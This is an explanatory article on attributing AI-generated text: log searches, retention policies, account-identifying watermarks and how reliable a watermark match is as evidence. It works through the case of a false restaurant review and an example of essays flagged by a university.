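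Estimating a text's probability from entropy works best for long texts. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) relies on a theorem about −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to a token it chose. As a text gets longer, the average of −log₂ p over its tokens approaches the model's average entropy along the text.

The calculation also treats every answer as equally likely, but some are much more likely than others. Suppose every step is a choice between one token at 90% and another at 10%, like "overcast" and "grey". The entropy is 0.47 bits per token, close to the assumed 0.5. The most likely 20-token answer has the 90% token at every step. Its probability is 0.9²⁰, or 12%, so about 120,000 of the million people would get it.

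At 200 tokens, the most likely answer has a probability of only about 1 in 1.4 billion. Two people's answers match at any one step with a probability of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and at all 200 steps with a probability of about 6 in 10¹⁸. Across 500 billion pairs, the chance of any match is still only about 3 in a million, though this is far higher than the first estimate.

Two other simplifications are that everyone sends the same prompt and that the software picks each token at random. People's prompts usually differ, which makes repeats rarer. But at a temperature of zero, the model should give the same answer to everyone who sends the same prompt. Changes in server load can still alter the answer slightly, but in a test Parikh cites, Qwen3 235B produced only 80 different answers in 1,000 runs at temperature zero. Aaronson's watermark would also cause repeats.

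### Measured entropy and shared ideas

Real entropy can be well above or below 0.5 bits. Yang and colleagues measured it in open-weight models as a *branching factor*, the effective number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step. A branching factor of B corresponds to log₂ B bits. Four models trained to follow instructions or to reason had factors of 1.23 to 1.31 on science and mathematics exam questions, while a model tuned in a similar way had a factor of 2.17 when it wrote stories. Applied to answers of two lengths, these averages give:

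| Kind of text | Entropy per token | Typical 20-token answer | Typical 200-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam answers | 0.3–0.4 bits | 1 in 64 to 1 in 256 | 1 in 10¹⁸ to 1 in 10²⁴ |
| The assumed average | 0.5 bits | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 10³⁰ |
| Stories | 1.1 bits | 1 in 4 million | 1 in 10⁶⁶ |

Part of the gap comes from the temperature setting, which was 0.6 for the exam answers and 1 for the stories. The subject also matters, as *WaterMod* (2025) found lower entropy in mathematical reasoning and computer code than in ordinary prose. The models date from early 2025 or before, so current commercial models may differ.

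Entropy also varies within an answer. Yang and colleagues found that training models to be helpful can cut the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens, from about 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. It often falls further as the answer continues. A stock opening sentence is therefore much more likely to recur than an equally long passage from an untuned model.

Very short answers often repeat, even between models. *The One-Word Census* (2026) put each of 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", to 105 models eight times. Asked to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. For 28 of the requests, one answer made up at least 80% of responses. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) tested six models on puzzles with several valid solutions. Each model strongly favoured one solution, and on one set of problems any two models had the same favourite 63% to 91%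 of the time, compared with about 30% if one had chosen at random.

Longer answers can share an idea without sharing the words. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 metaphors about time from each of 25 models and described two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. It also found some word-for-word overlaps between models. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examined the answers and found one dominant image and many different, less common ones. It also found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt still exceeded the score that the original paper had treated as a sign of convergence.

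Searching by meaning can turn up false matches, because two users' answers can look alike simply because both users asked the same question. An exact search for a long passage avoids this problem.

### How a provider searches its records

The restaurant owner's lawyer might ask a provider to search its records for the false comment. The provider can begin with an *exact search*. It removes differences that copying may have introduced, such as extra spaces or curly quotation marks, then looks for the comment as an unbroken string in its stored answers. To speed this up, it can store a *hash* of each answer, a short number calculated from the text. Identical texts have identical hashes, but the hash of the whole answer won't match if the poster copied only one paragraph or changed a single comma.

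A search by *hashed fragments* still works after small edits. The provider cuts every stored answer into overlapping runs of, say, ten tokens and hashes each run. The restaurant comment of 330 tokens contains 321 such runs. If the poster replaced ten tokens, each replacement would change at most ten runs, so at least 221 would still match. The provider then looks for the conversation that shares the most runs with the comment. Shorter runs are more likely to remain intact after editing, but they are also more likely to be common phrases.

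*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) uses a *Bloom filter*, a compact way of storing text fragments, to check a model's output against its training data. The filter is a long row of bits that all start at 0. For each fragment, several hash functions pick positions in the row, and the software sets those bits to 1. To check a new fragment, the software looks at the bits the same functions pick for it. If any of them is still 0, the fragment was never stored. If all are 1, it probably was, although other fragments may have set those bits.

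The designer can choose how often such coincidences occur. At a rate of 1%, an unrelated paragraph with 321 fragments would produce about three false hits, so a few hits are weak evidence. A basic Bloom filter also doesn't record where a fragment came from, so the provider would need a separate index to link fragments to conversations.

Heavy rewording may leave no fragment intact, and the provider then has to *search by meaning*. A language model turns each stored answer into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software does the same with the comment and compares its vector a with each stored vector b:

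similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line multiplies their lengths as vectors. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, so their similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Real vectors contain many more numbers. An unedited copy scores 1, and the provider reports a match if the highest score exceeds a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more reworded texts but also wrongly matches more unrelated ones.

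### Tests on reworded text

Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known early test in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*. They built a model called DIPPER that rewords whole paragraphs and can change sentence order. They searched for the originals of 2,000 reworded passages in two large databases of machine-written text, one in the style of Project Gutenberg books and the other in the style of Wikipedia. They set the threshold so that the search wrongly flagged 1% of human-written texts.

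| Stored passages | Reworded book passages detected | Reworded Wikipedia passages detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| 15 million | 97.3% | 80.4% |

The search always found unedited text, but its success with paraphrases depended heavily on length. In a database of 2 million passages, it detected fewer than a quarter of paraphrases when it had 20 tokens to search with, and the detection rate rose with length until it levelled off at about 50 tokens.

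These results come from BM25, a standard search-engine method that looks for shared words and gives rare ones more weight. In a smaller test with 9,000 stored answers, BM25 detected 95.2% of the most heavily reworded texts from one model, while a method that compares meanings detected 75.4%. A reworded accusation would probably still contain the restaurant's name, which is useful for BM25 because it is rare.

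The figures don't measure how often such a search finds the right conversation. Krishna and colleagues counted a detection whenever any stored passage scored above the threshold, whether or not it was the original. Such a match is enough to show that a model probably wrote the text, but an investigator who wants to name an account needs the correct entry.

The databases were also small by commercial standards. ChatGPT had about 2 billion visits a month in 2023, so at one answer per visit it would have produced 15 million answers in less than six hours. Krishna and colleagues point out that as a database grows, more of its entries on popular topics will resemble one another. An investigator can reduce this problem by searching only records from the period in which somebody could have written the text. For the restaurant comment, that excludes records made after it appeared online.

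Storage is a minor obstacle. They estimated that a month of ChatGPT's answers, at 500 tokens per visit, would take up about 5 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. They were more concerned about privacy, since anyone with access to the search could use it to probe other people's conversations. They suggested limiting access to trusted users and answering only yes or no. If the answer were yes, the restaurant owner would learn that the provider's model had probably written the comment, but not who had asked for it.

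*Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, describes a later experiment in which five successive rounds of paraphrasing reduced the method's detection accuracy by 75%. The survey leaves open whether the search failed to recognise the same meaning or the paraphrasing had changed the meaning. If the meaning had changed, the attack would be less useful to someone who wanted to make a particular accusation.

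### A complete record as the standard

*Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* describes what a provider could decide with a perfect record. This record is a ledger that lists every prompt and response in order. The provider can add entries but never change or remove them. A rule selects the passages in each response that count as the provider's own. A text is attributable to the provider if the rule has selected it in at least one entry. A more tolerant version also accepts texts that differ from a selected passage in a limited number of places.

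The rule can't select everything, because common phrases and anything a user told the model to repeat would then count as the provider's text. For example, someone could type "copy:" followed by a page of *The Hobbit*, and the page would enter the ledger as the model's output. The paper therefore requires that any text fixed before the ledger began have almost no chance of being selected, even if someone tries to plant it.

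To meet this requirement, the rule must reject passages that were very likely given the prompt. The prompt almost completely determined the page of *The Hobbit*, whereas a newly composed answer of 200 tokens might have 100 bits of entropy. With such a rule, a provider could use a complete ledger to determine whether its model had composed a text. Even if two companies ran the same model, almost no text would be attributable to both. The matching entry would also contain the prompt, and the provider could store the account and time with it.

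A watermark can approximate the yes-or-no part of this decision without a stored record. The provider fixes a key before the first conversation and uses it to generate every response. The paper calls a watermark *faithful* if nobody with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of finding a text for which the detector's result differs from the ledger's. It shows that a faithful watermark is possible for an artificial model that always outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability.

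The method falls short for ordinary language models. These models favor some choices over others, so the software can't reproduce the watermark's pattern perfectly in the text, and the detector has to tolerate some errors. Suppose it accepts up to 20 errors in 100 positions, allowing 10 for imperfect marking and 10 for later editing. A user who asks the model for random bits gets a perfect copy of the pattern, because the model has no preference for either bit. The user can then change 15 bits and the detector will still accept the result, although the ledger's rule would allow only 10 changes.

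If every user's text carries the same watermark, the restaurant owner can learn at most whether the provider's model generated the text, even when the watermark is reliable. A yes-or-no search of the provider's records would also show this. Finding the conversation still requires a stored copy of it.

### How long the records last

Providers' real records have gaps, many of them deliberate. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), updated in June, sets these periods for people in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland:

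| Conversation | How long OpenAI keeps it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ChatGPT chat | Until the user deletes it |
| Deleted chat | Up to 30 days after deletion, with exceptions |
| Temporary Chat, a mode that leaves no entry in the user's history | Up to 30 days, with exceptions |
| Chat needed for security, safety or legal reasons | Longer, with no fixed limit |
| API and business use | As agreed with the customer |

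The exceptions could matter in an investigation. OpenAI may keep content that led it to ban an account, and it may keep data for as long as a legal duty such as a subpoena requires. If a user has allowed OpenAI to train on their chats, it may also keep text that it has already separated from the account. Searching that text could show that ChatGPT wrote the restaurant comment, but not which account asked for it. OpenAI says it won't try to identify people from such data unless the law requires it.

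Some business customers have *zero data retention*, which means the provider does not store their prompts or responses. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* gives ChatGPT Enterprise as an example. The provider then has no conversations to search, although the customer may have kept its own copies. If a business account does store conversations, OpenAI lets the account's administrators read them, so an employer might find a match without OpenAI's help.

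Whether a search succeeds can therefore depend on timing. Suppose the person behind the comment deleted the chat the next day and the restaurant owner took six weeks to find a lawyer. OpenAI would normally have removed the conversation by then. If the owner had obtained a court order in the first week, OpenAI might still have had the conversation and would have had to preserve it.

Krishna and colleagues argue that detecting AI text justifies temporarily overriding deletion requests, and that the GDPR's exceptions for legal claims and freedom of expression might permit it. Puccetti was less optimistic about the right to erasure. Relying on logs instead of watermarks means accepting either these gaps or much longer storage of private conversations.

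### What a match proves

An exact match for a long passage is strong evidence that a particular account received the text at a particular time. OpenAI collects account holders' names, contact details and payment information, and the IP address and time of each request, so a match may well lead to a person. The match doesn't show who published the text, because someone else may have done so.

A match also doesn't show that the text began in that conversation. Suppose the restaurant owner asks ChatGPT to translate the comment into Greek, and the reply repeats the original above the translation. OpenAI's records now contain the comment as ChatGPT's output, in the owner's account. If the real author used a Temporary Chat that OpenAI has since deleted, the owner's conversation may be the only match.

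The dates would clear the owner, because the conversation took place after the comment appeared. A conversation from before publication would be better evidence, but the text might already have circulated privately. The stored prompt is often more informative. If it contains the accusation, the model only repeated or edited it, whereas if it just asks for a one-star review about spoiled meat, the model composed the text.

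Some prompts are harder to interpret, such as a long document with a request to tidy it up. The provider could run the same version of the model on the stored prompt and calculate the probability of it producing the passage. A probability close to 1 would suggest that the model copied the passage from the prompt, while one near 2⁻¹⁰⁰ would suggest that the model composed it in that conversation.

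Models can also recite text from their training data. Krishna and colleagues give the example of the Gettysburg Address, which a search of provider records could find in the account of anyone who had asked for it. They suggest also searching the training data, because text that appears in both places is probably a quotation.

A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. Krishna and colleagues think a provider could defend itself in a lawsuit by using its records to show that its model did not write a malicious text. This would work only if the records were complete and the text had not been reworded beyond recognition. The restaurant owner would also have to ask each provider separately, and text from a privately run open-weight model would not be in any of their records.

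## Can a text carry an account identifier?

A provider can trace text to an account even after deleting the conversation, if the wording carries an identifier. The provider can either give every account its own watermark key, or use one key for everybody and write an account number into the text as a multi-bit message. Both methods require a customer list that connects the keys or numbers to accounts, but no record of what anyone wrote.

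In laboratory tests, a few hundred tokens of text can carry an account identifier. A scheme by Qu and colleagues, which later researchers have used as a benchmark, recovered a 20-bit number without error from 97.6% of 200-token texts. Twenty bits are enough to identify about a million accounts. A billion accounts would need about 30 bits, and longer numbers are harder to recover.

### One key for each account

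A provider can give each account its own key for an ordinary zero-bit watermark, such as green lists. To trace the restaurant paragraph, the provider tests it with every account's key.

With so many keys, some will match the text by chance. If each test has a false positive rate of 1%, a billion tests produce about 10 million false matches. To expect no more than 0.01 false matches in the whole search, the provider has to lower the rate for each key to 0.01 / 10⁹, or 10⁻¹¹. The test must then require many more green tokens, so it needs a longer text.

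An idealised example shows how much longer the text must be. Suppose half the vocabulary is green at every step, 70% of the tokens in marked text are green, and the tokens are independent. In a marked text of T tokens, an average of 0.5T are green under a wrong key, with a standard deviation of 0.5√T. Under the right key, the average is 0.7T, with a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 × T), or about 0.458√T.

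The provider sets its threshold z standard deviations above the wrong key's average, where z depends on the false positive rate it will accept. To find the mark 95% of the time, the right key's average has to be 1.645 of its own standard deviations above that threshold:

0.7T − 1.645 × 0.458√T = 0.5T + z × 0.5√T

Dividing by √T and rearranging gives:

√T = (0.5z + 0.754) / 0.2

For one key at 1%, z is 2.33, so √T is 9.6 and T is about 90. For a rate of 10⁻¹¹, z is 6.71, so √T is 20.5 and T is about 420. The same formula covers smaller searches:

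| Keys tested | False positive rate for each key | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | about 90 |
| 10 | 0.1% | about 130 |
| 1 million | 10⁻⁸ | about 320 |
| 1 billion | 10⁻¹¹ | about 420 |

The last search tests a billion times as many keys as the first but needs less than five times as much text. The restaurant paragraph has 330 tokens, which is more than enough for a search of ten suspects but a little short for a search of a billion accounts. The larger search would find the right key about three times in four.

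Computing time is a bigger obstacle. Cohen and colleagues note that a provider with separate keys would have to try all of them to learn whether a text carried any mark, which is too slow for routine uses such as spam filtering. A similar scheme by Fernandez and colleagues gives every possible message its own green lists, so reading a text means trying every message. For that scheme, Qu and colleagues measured 110 seconds per text for 24-bit messages, of which there are about 17 million, and estimated eight hours for 32-bit ones. At that pace, trying a billion candidates would take about two hours, which would still be fast enough for a court case.

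### Writing a number into the text

Qu and colleagues avoid the long search by splitting the account number into segments. With about a million accounts, each number can be written as 20 bits, which the software splits into four segments of five bits. Each segment has a value from 0 to 31. For account 345,678, the values are 10, 17, 18 and 14.

The software then adds two check segments using a *Reed–Solomon code*, an error-correcting code also used in storage devices and digital communications. The code treats the account number as a curve and the six segments as points on it, any four of which determine the curve. If one segment is wrong, the other five still lie on a single curve, so the decoder can identify the wrong one and discard it.

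Each token the model writes carries one segment, which a secret table selects based on the previous token. Suppose the text ends in "was" and the table assigns "was" to the second segment, whose value is 17. The software combines the secret key, the word "was" and the number 17 to choose the green half of the vocabulary, and raises the probability of every green token. If the second segment had been 18, a different half would have been green.

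To read the account number, the detector uses the same table to sort the tokens of a 200-token text into six groups of about 33. For each group, it tries all 32 possible values and counts how many tokens would have been green under each. Most tokens are green under the right value, compared with about half under a wrong one. The detector takes the value with the highest count in each group, and the code corrects the result if one segment is wrong. This takes 6 × 32 = 192 counts, while trying every account number would take more than a million.

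Long segments also spread tokens more evenly across the message. An earlier scheme by Yoo and colleagues likewise used the previous token to decide which part of the message each token carries, but its parts were only one to three bits long. Because "the" alone made up 3.4% of the tokens in a large collection of web text, some bits got many tokens and others got few or none. In Qu and colleagues' example of 16 bits and 200 tokens, one bit gets 23 tokens and another gets three. When they group the bits into four segments, each gets between 48 and 56. They also use word frequencies to build the secret table, so that the segments get nearly equal numbers of tokens.

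They tested both schemes on 200-token texts, mainly from Llama 2, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters:

| Message length | Accounts it can number | Whole message correct, Qu | Whole message correct, Yoo | Reading time, Qu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 bits | 4,096 | 98.8% | 86.4% | 0.04 s |
| 16 bits | 65,536 | 98.0% | 73.6% | 0.06 s |
| 20 bits | about 1 million | 97.6% | 49.2% | 0.10 s |
| 24 bits | about 17 million | 96.0% | 30.4% | 0.18 s |
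| 32 bits | about 4.3 billion | 94.0% | 8.4% | 0.6 s |

A detector has to read every bit of an account number correctly, because a number with one wrong bit belongs to somebody else. Even if it read each of 30 bits correctly 99% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get the whole number right only 74% of the time.

The scheme also survived moderate editing. The 20-bit number was still readable in 90% of texts after the researchers mixed in other text, in 86.4% after they swapped letters for lookalikes, and in 80% after a program paraphrased the text. They also proved that after 17 token insertions, deletions or substitutions, an average text has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a wrong result. They did not test rewriting by hand, arguing that people who use a model to save effort won't rewrite its output themselves. That is reasonable for bulk spam, but someone posting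 a single malicious restaurant comment might well spend ten minutes rewriting it.

A decoder like this can also find an account number in unmarked text, because it always picks the best value for each segment, even when every value fits badly. The six segments it reads from such text are close to random. For each valid message, the decoder accepts 187 combinations of segments, the exact one and the 186 that differ from it in one segment. With 2²⁰ valid messages and 2³⁰ possible combinations, about 18% of random results would decode to some account. The provider therefore needs a separate test of whether the text is marked. *Block-wise Codeword Embedding for Reliable Multi-bit Text Watermarking* reports that existing multi-bit methods can wrongly label human writing as watermarked. Its own method still found 96.5% of marked texts, at a false positive rate of 2%, after a program had replaced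 10% of the words with synonyms.

### Results from 2026

Newer schemes recover numbers about as accurately as Qu and colleagues did, and some interfere less with the model's choice of words. Park and colleagues used a method that is unbiased in the same sense as Aaronson's and recovered a 32-bit message from 89.8% of 200-token texts, compared with 20.8% for an earlier scheme called BiMark. With 16-bit messages, their method was still correct 86% of the time after substitutions in 10% of the text.

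*ARGH-Mark*, by Li, Chen and colleagues, repeats the message throughout the text and inserts a fixed pattern, called an anchor, at regular intervals. If someone deletes a few words, the detector can find its place again at the next anchor. The paper also retests the scheme by Qu and colleagues on other models, with somewhat lower results than the original paper reported.

| Scheme | Model and task | 32 bits in 200 tokens, whole message correct |
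|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | Llama 2, continuing Wikipedia text | 94.0% |
| The same scheme, retested | Guanaco, continuing web text | 90.5% |
| The same scheme, retested | Llama 3, news summaries | 91.0% |
| Li and colleagues | Guanaco, continuing web text | 96.0% |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3, news summaries | 90.0% |
| Park and colleagues | Their own tests | 89.8% |

The tests used different models and settings, so differences of a few percentage points between their results mean little. Together they suggest that a 200-token text can carry a number long enough to be unique to each account at a major provider, but that a detector will fail to recover it exactly from roughly one in ten or twenty unedited texts. Recovery is more reliable with longer texts. Li and colleagues report a 99.9% success rate for 32 bits at 384 tokens.

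Shorter texts can carry an identifier if there are fewer accounts to tell apart. In *Look It Up*, Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk (2026) give each account a longer string of bits from a secret codebook. The detector reads a string from the text and finds the nearest entry, allowing for missing and extra bits. They report near-perfect recovery of 16 to 24 bits from 200 tokens, and strong results from 127 tokens with base models, which have not been trained as chatbots and whose word choices are usually less predictable. At 24 bits, the codebook already has almost 17 million entries.

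*LLM-Text Watermarking based on Lagrange Interpolation* (2025), by the same three researchers, uses the account number to define a straight line and embeds points from that line in the text. Two points determine a line and a third confirms it, so an investigator can recover the number from as few as three intact points. The method works reliably when each point takes up 32 tokens, one bit per token, so a single changed word can destroy a point.

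Gloaguen and colleagues let every token carry some evidence about every bit. As the model writes, their software concentrates on the bits that are still weakly marked. They tested messages of up to 64 bits, enough to hold an account number and the time of writing to the second. Their detector reports how confident it is in each bit, which is more useful to an investigator than the decoded number alone. If 27 of 30 bits are certain and three are doubtful, the investigator knows that the text could have come from any of eight accounts. *StealthInk* also embeds a user ID, along with a time and a model ID.

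### When several accounts contribute

If the accuser and two friends produced the restaurant comment together using three accounts, a decoder that expects one account number would read some segments from each. The mixture might match no account, or match that of an uninvolved fourth person.

Cohen and colleagues designed a watermark for this situation. Its detection function determines whether a text is marked, and its tracing function returns a possibly empty list of accused accounts.

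Each account gets a string of L bits called a codeword. Each position in the codeword has two secret keys, one for 0 and one for 1. The model writes in *blocks*, stretches of text with enough entropy to carry a zero-bit watermark. For each block, the software picks a position at random and marks the block with the key for the account's bit at that position. If the seventh bit is 1, for example, the software marks a block assigned to position 7 with that position's key for 1.

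The tracing function tries all 2L keys on a text. It fills in the positions whose keys it finds and leaves the others blank. For a 30-bit codeword, this takes 60 tests instead of a billion.

Earlier proofs of robustness covered a single answer to a single prompt. But users ask for several versions, revise their prompts and combine pieces of different answers. Cohen and colleagues prove that tracing still works, except with negligible probability, if the published text contains recognisable versions of enough blocks. The blocks can be in any order and come from any of the user's conversations. How much editing a block can survive depends on the underlying zero-bit watermark.

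"Enough" is a large number, because blocks land on positions at random and some positions fill up several times before others get their first block. To fill all L positions, the proof asks for this many blocks:

k = L (ln L + λ)

The chance that any position stays empty is then at most e^−λ. For 30 positions and a 1% chance of failure, λ is 4.6 and k is 30 × (3.4 + 4.6), or 240 blocks. If a block needed only 90 tokens, as in the calculation for a single key, the text would have to be about 21,600 tokens, or 16,000 words. The restaurant comment is far too short, but a romance scammer's bot might write that much over a few weeks, and its messages would count together if each could hold a block. One block is enough to detect that the model wrote something.

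Qu and colleagues tested this approach on 200-token texts, which are far too short for the proof to apply. It recovered 20-bit messages 78.4% of the time and 32-bit messages 27.2%. They also object that deleting a whole sentence can remove several blocks at once.

Cohen and colleagues handle groups by using a *fingerprinting code* instead of ordinary account numbers. Where all three friends' codewords have a 1, the merged text can show only a 1 or a blank. Where the codewords differ, it can show either value. The codewords are long enough that, whatever mixture the group produces, the tracing function names at least one member and nobody outside the group, except with negligible probability. The proof covers groups up to a size chosen in advance.

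This protection requires very long codewords. Cohen and colleagues give the length of one well-known code as 100c² ln(n)λ, where c is the largest group and n is the number of accounts. For groups of three among a billion accounts, with λ at 4.6 again, that is about 86,000 bits instead of 30. They mention a shorter code but could not work out its details to their satisfaction. Tracing is also slower because the function must compare the recovered string with every account's codeword, although it can check a short list of suspects quickly.

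The proof also assumes that nobody without the keys can tell marked text from unmarked text, however many answers they collect. Green lists and Aaronson's watermark don't meet that standard. With a watermark that falls short, a group might work out which blocks carry the same bit and publish only those, leaving most of the codeword blank. Cohen and colleagues can then guarantee tracing only if the group publishes nearly everything the model wrote for it. They suspect weaker watermarks would still be good enough in practice.

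### The cost to the text

Much of the accuracy in these tests comes from strongly favouring green tokens. Qu and colleagues multiply the odds of a green token by about 400, compared with the factor of 7.4 typical of other research. In their main tests, the software then took the most likely token. It therefore chose a green token unless some red token was more than about 400 times as likely as any green one. In the sentence about the weather, the software would choose "grey" over "overcast" whenever "grey" was green and "overcast" was red, although the model gave "grey" only a 10% chance.

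With a weaker push toward green tokens, each token can carry less of the account number. If 70% of tokens are green, as in the idealised example, each token reveals at most 1 − 0.881 = 0.119 bits about the message, where 0.881 is the entropy of a 70–30 choice. A 30-bit number then needs at least 250 tokens, whatever code is used. If 95% were green, the minimum would be about 42.

Qu and colleagues found little loss of quality. They asked 25 people to rate 100 marked and 100 unmarked texts from Llama 2 on a scale of 1 to 5, and the marked texts averaged 3.84 and the unmarked ones 3.82. But a small model from 2023 makes plenty of odd word choices on its own, so this is weak evidence of whether readers would notice such a strong bias in word choice in text from a current model.

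Unbiased schemes avoid the problem on average, but an early one, by Boroujeny and colleagues, can fail to distinguish accounts. It breaks each token into 17 yes-or-no choices and shifts the random number behind each choice by an amount that depends on the message. With 20-bit messages, two neighbouring account numbers get nearly the same shift, so the chance that they lead to different results at any one choice is only 1 in 2¹⁹. Qu and colleagues calculate that across the 3,400 choices in a 200-token text, both accounts would get the same words more than 99% of the time, in which case no detector could tell them apart.

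### Code and other predictable text

An unbiased watermark can't carry more information than the model's choices contain. A 20-token reply with 10 bits of entropy can distinguish about 1,000 accounts at best. The restaurant paragraph, with 165 bits, has room for a 30-bit account number and a good deal of error correction. A text that the model only lightly corrected may have no room for an identifier.

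Code has many steps where only one token is possible, and these weaken the mark. Suppose half the tokens in a program are forced in this way. Forced tokens are green only half the time, so the overall share of green tokens falls from 70% to 60%. Finding the right key among a billion then takes about 1,700 tokens instead of 420, unless the detector can recognise the forced tokens and skip them.

*WaterMod* is designed to make better use of predictable text. It ranks the candidates for the next token by probability and assigns them in turn to several classes. It then boosts the probability of the tokens in the class that matches the next digit of the message. With four classes, each token can carry two bits, and each class includes one of the four most likely candidates. But when only one token is possible, it always falls in the first class, even if the message requires a different digit.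 The detector has to outweigh such errors with evidence from other tokens.

The detector must run the model on the text again to rebuild the ranking. *PURA* (2026) also runs a model over the text during decoding, because its watermark puts more bits into tokens with higher entropy and the detector must locate them. Running a model takes more computation than looking up green lists. It may also be less accurate for a comment found online, since the investigator usually doesn't have the original prompt, which affects the probabilities.

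### Whether providers do this

As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that any major provider puts account identifiers in its text. Anthropic and OpenAI say their watermarks carry no information about the user. *WaterMod* classes SynthID-Text, the Google method that Anthropic adapted, as zero-bit, meaning that the watermark can be detected but carries no message. That classification describes the published method and does not by itself rule out a separate key for each account. Gloaguen and colleagues note that companies already use watermarks commercially, but don't name any company that embeds user IDs.

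## How reliable is a match as evidence?

In OpenAI's own tests of textGrain, at a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones. The rate was lower for mathematics, but Rijo notes that the text of OpenAI's page doesn't give a percentage. According to 樊, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms reduced detection in 400-token texts from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% reduced it to 17%.

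### Why length and subject matter

Every's *Claude’s Text Watermark, Explained* (2026) illustrates the effect of length with a paragraph in which eight words could easily have been different. Seven of the eight fit the key's pattern in a watermarked version, while four fit by chance in an unmarked one. If each word in an unmarked text has an even chance of fitting, seven or more of the eight will fit in 3.5% of such texts, which is far too often to justify an accusation. With 80 such words, 70 or more would fit by chance in fewer than two unmarked texts in a trillion.

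The subject matters because some kinds of writing leave the model little choice. For Aaronson's scheme, Sander and colleagues give a lower limit for the average score of a marked text:

average score ≥ T + (π²/6 − 1) × H

T is the number of tokens, which is also the average score of an unmarked text, and H is the entropy of the whole text in natural units. Each bit of entropy adds at least 0.45 points. The restaurant paragraph, with 330 tokens and 165 bits, should therefore score at least 74 points above the unmarked average. Chance typically moves the total by about √330, or 18 points, so a gain of that size is easy to detect. A mathematical text of the same length with a fifth of the entropy might gain only 15 points, which chance could easily produce. The signal grows in proportion to length, while chance variation grows only with the square root of length, so halving the entropy per token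 means the detector needs about four times as much text.

Mixing marked text with other writing also weakens the result. If a blogger quotes the restaurant paragraph in an article of 3,300 tokens, the paragraph still adds 74 points, but chance now shifts the total by about 57. A test of the whole article at a 1% false positive rate would probably fail to detect the mark. Sander and colleagues' detector for Meta's TextSeal also searches for marked passages within a document. It still detected the mark with high confidence when other text made the document ten times as long, while tests of the whole document failed.

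Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee calculated how much of a mark has to survive editing for any test to find it. Suppose a text has 10,000 tokens and the model gave its most likely token a probability of 96% at each step. Leaving aside constant factors, about 25% of the tokens would have to keep textGrain's mark, compared with about 5% for Aaronson's. The theory describes how detection changes as texts get longer, so these percentages illustrate the gap between the two marks but don't predict a real detector's performance.

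### Results for other watermarks

*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) tested two older kinds of watermark on answers from a small open-weight model. The answers averaged about 360 tokens, and the test allowed only one false positive in 1,000, a stricter setting than OpenAI's.

| Watermark | Marked texts missed after changes to 10% of the text | Marked texts missed after rephrasing |
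|---|---|---|
| Aaronson's, one key | 1.5% | 70.4% |
| Aaronson's, two keys | 6.7% | 82.0% |
| Green list, one key | 8.6% | 90.1% |
| Green list, two keys | 34.4% | 95.2% |

At a more lenient setting, OpenAI's detector missed 34% of texts after a similar amount of editing. This comparison doesn't prove textGrain is weaker, because the small model was answering open-ended questions at a temperature of 1, which probably gave it more choice of words. After rephrasing, all four watermarks failed most of the time. Xiang Li, textGrain's first author, told China Science Daily that the watermark mainly helps against people who copy and paste AI text unchanged.

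The comparisons for SynthID-Text, the method behind Claude's watermark, come from competitors. OpenAI says textGrain "matched or exceeded" it but publishes no figures. Sander and colleagues report that TextSeal's mark was easier to detect than SynthID-Text's when both allowed the same variety between answers. Anthropic describes the limits of its own version in words rather than figures. Kanchwala, in *Anthropic Explains How Claude's New Text Watermark Works & Flags Its Limitations*, reports that the mark remains detectable after a text is copied or edited to some extent, but that the method may not work for brief passages or ones that mainly state facts. In tests, Nemecek and colleagues could barely detect the public version of SynthID-Text in code.

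### How many flagged essays are wrongly flagged

Suppose a university tests 1,000 essays, 50 of which contain OpenAI's watermark. With a false positive rate of 1%, the detector should wrongly flag 9.5 of the other 950. OpenAI's detection rates determine how many marked essays it finds:

| The marked essays | Share found | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Wrong flags as a share of all flags |
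|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 tokens, unedited | 95% | 47.5 | 9.5 | 17% |
| 200 tokens, unedited | 80% | 40 | 9.5 | 19% |
| 400 tokens, 10% of words replaced | 66% | 33 | 9.5 | 22% |
| 400 tokens, 25% of words replaced | 17% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 53% |

When students reword their AI text, they are less likely to be flagged, and the remaining flags become less reliable. In the last row, a flagged essay is slightly more likely to be unmarked than marked.

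Odds give the same result more quickly. The detection rate divided by the false positive rate is 95 for unedited 400-token essays, and a match multiplies the odds that an essay is watermarked by that number. Before the test, the odds were 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. After a match, they are 95 to 19, or 5 to 1. If only five of the 1,000 essays were watermarked, about 68% of the same detector's flags would be wrong. If 500 were, about 1% would be wrong. The university usually doesn't know how many essays are watermarked, so it can't work out how reliable a flag is from the detector's error rates alone.

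These flags are "correct" only in that they detect the watermark. Some of the students may have used ChatGPT in ways the university allows, as in the grammar-help simulation by Xie and colleagues.

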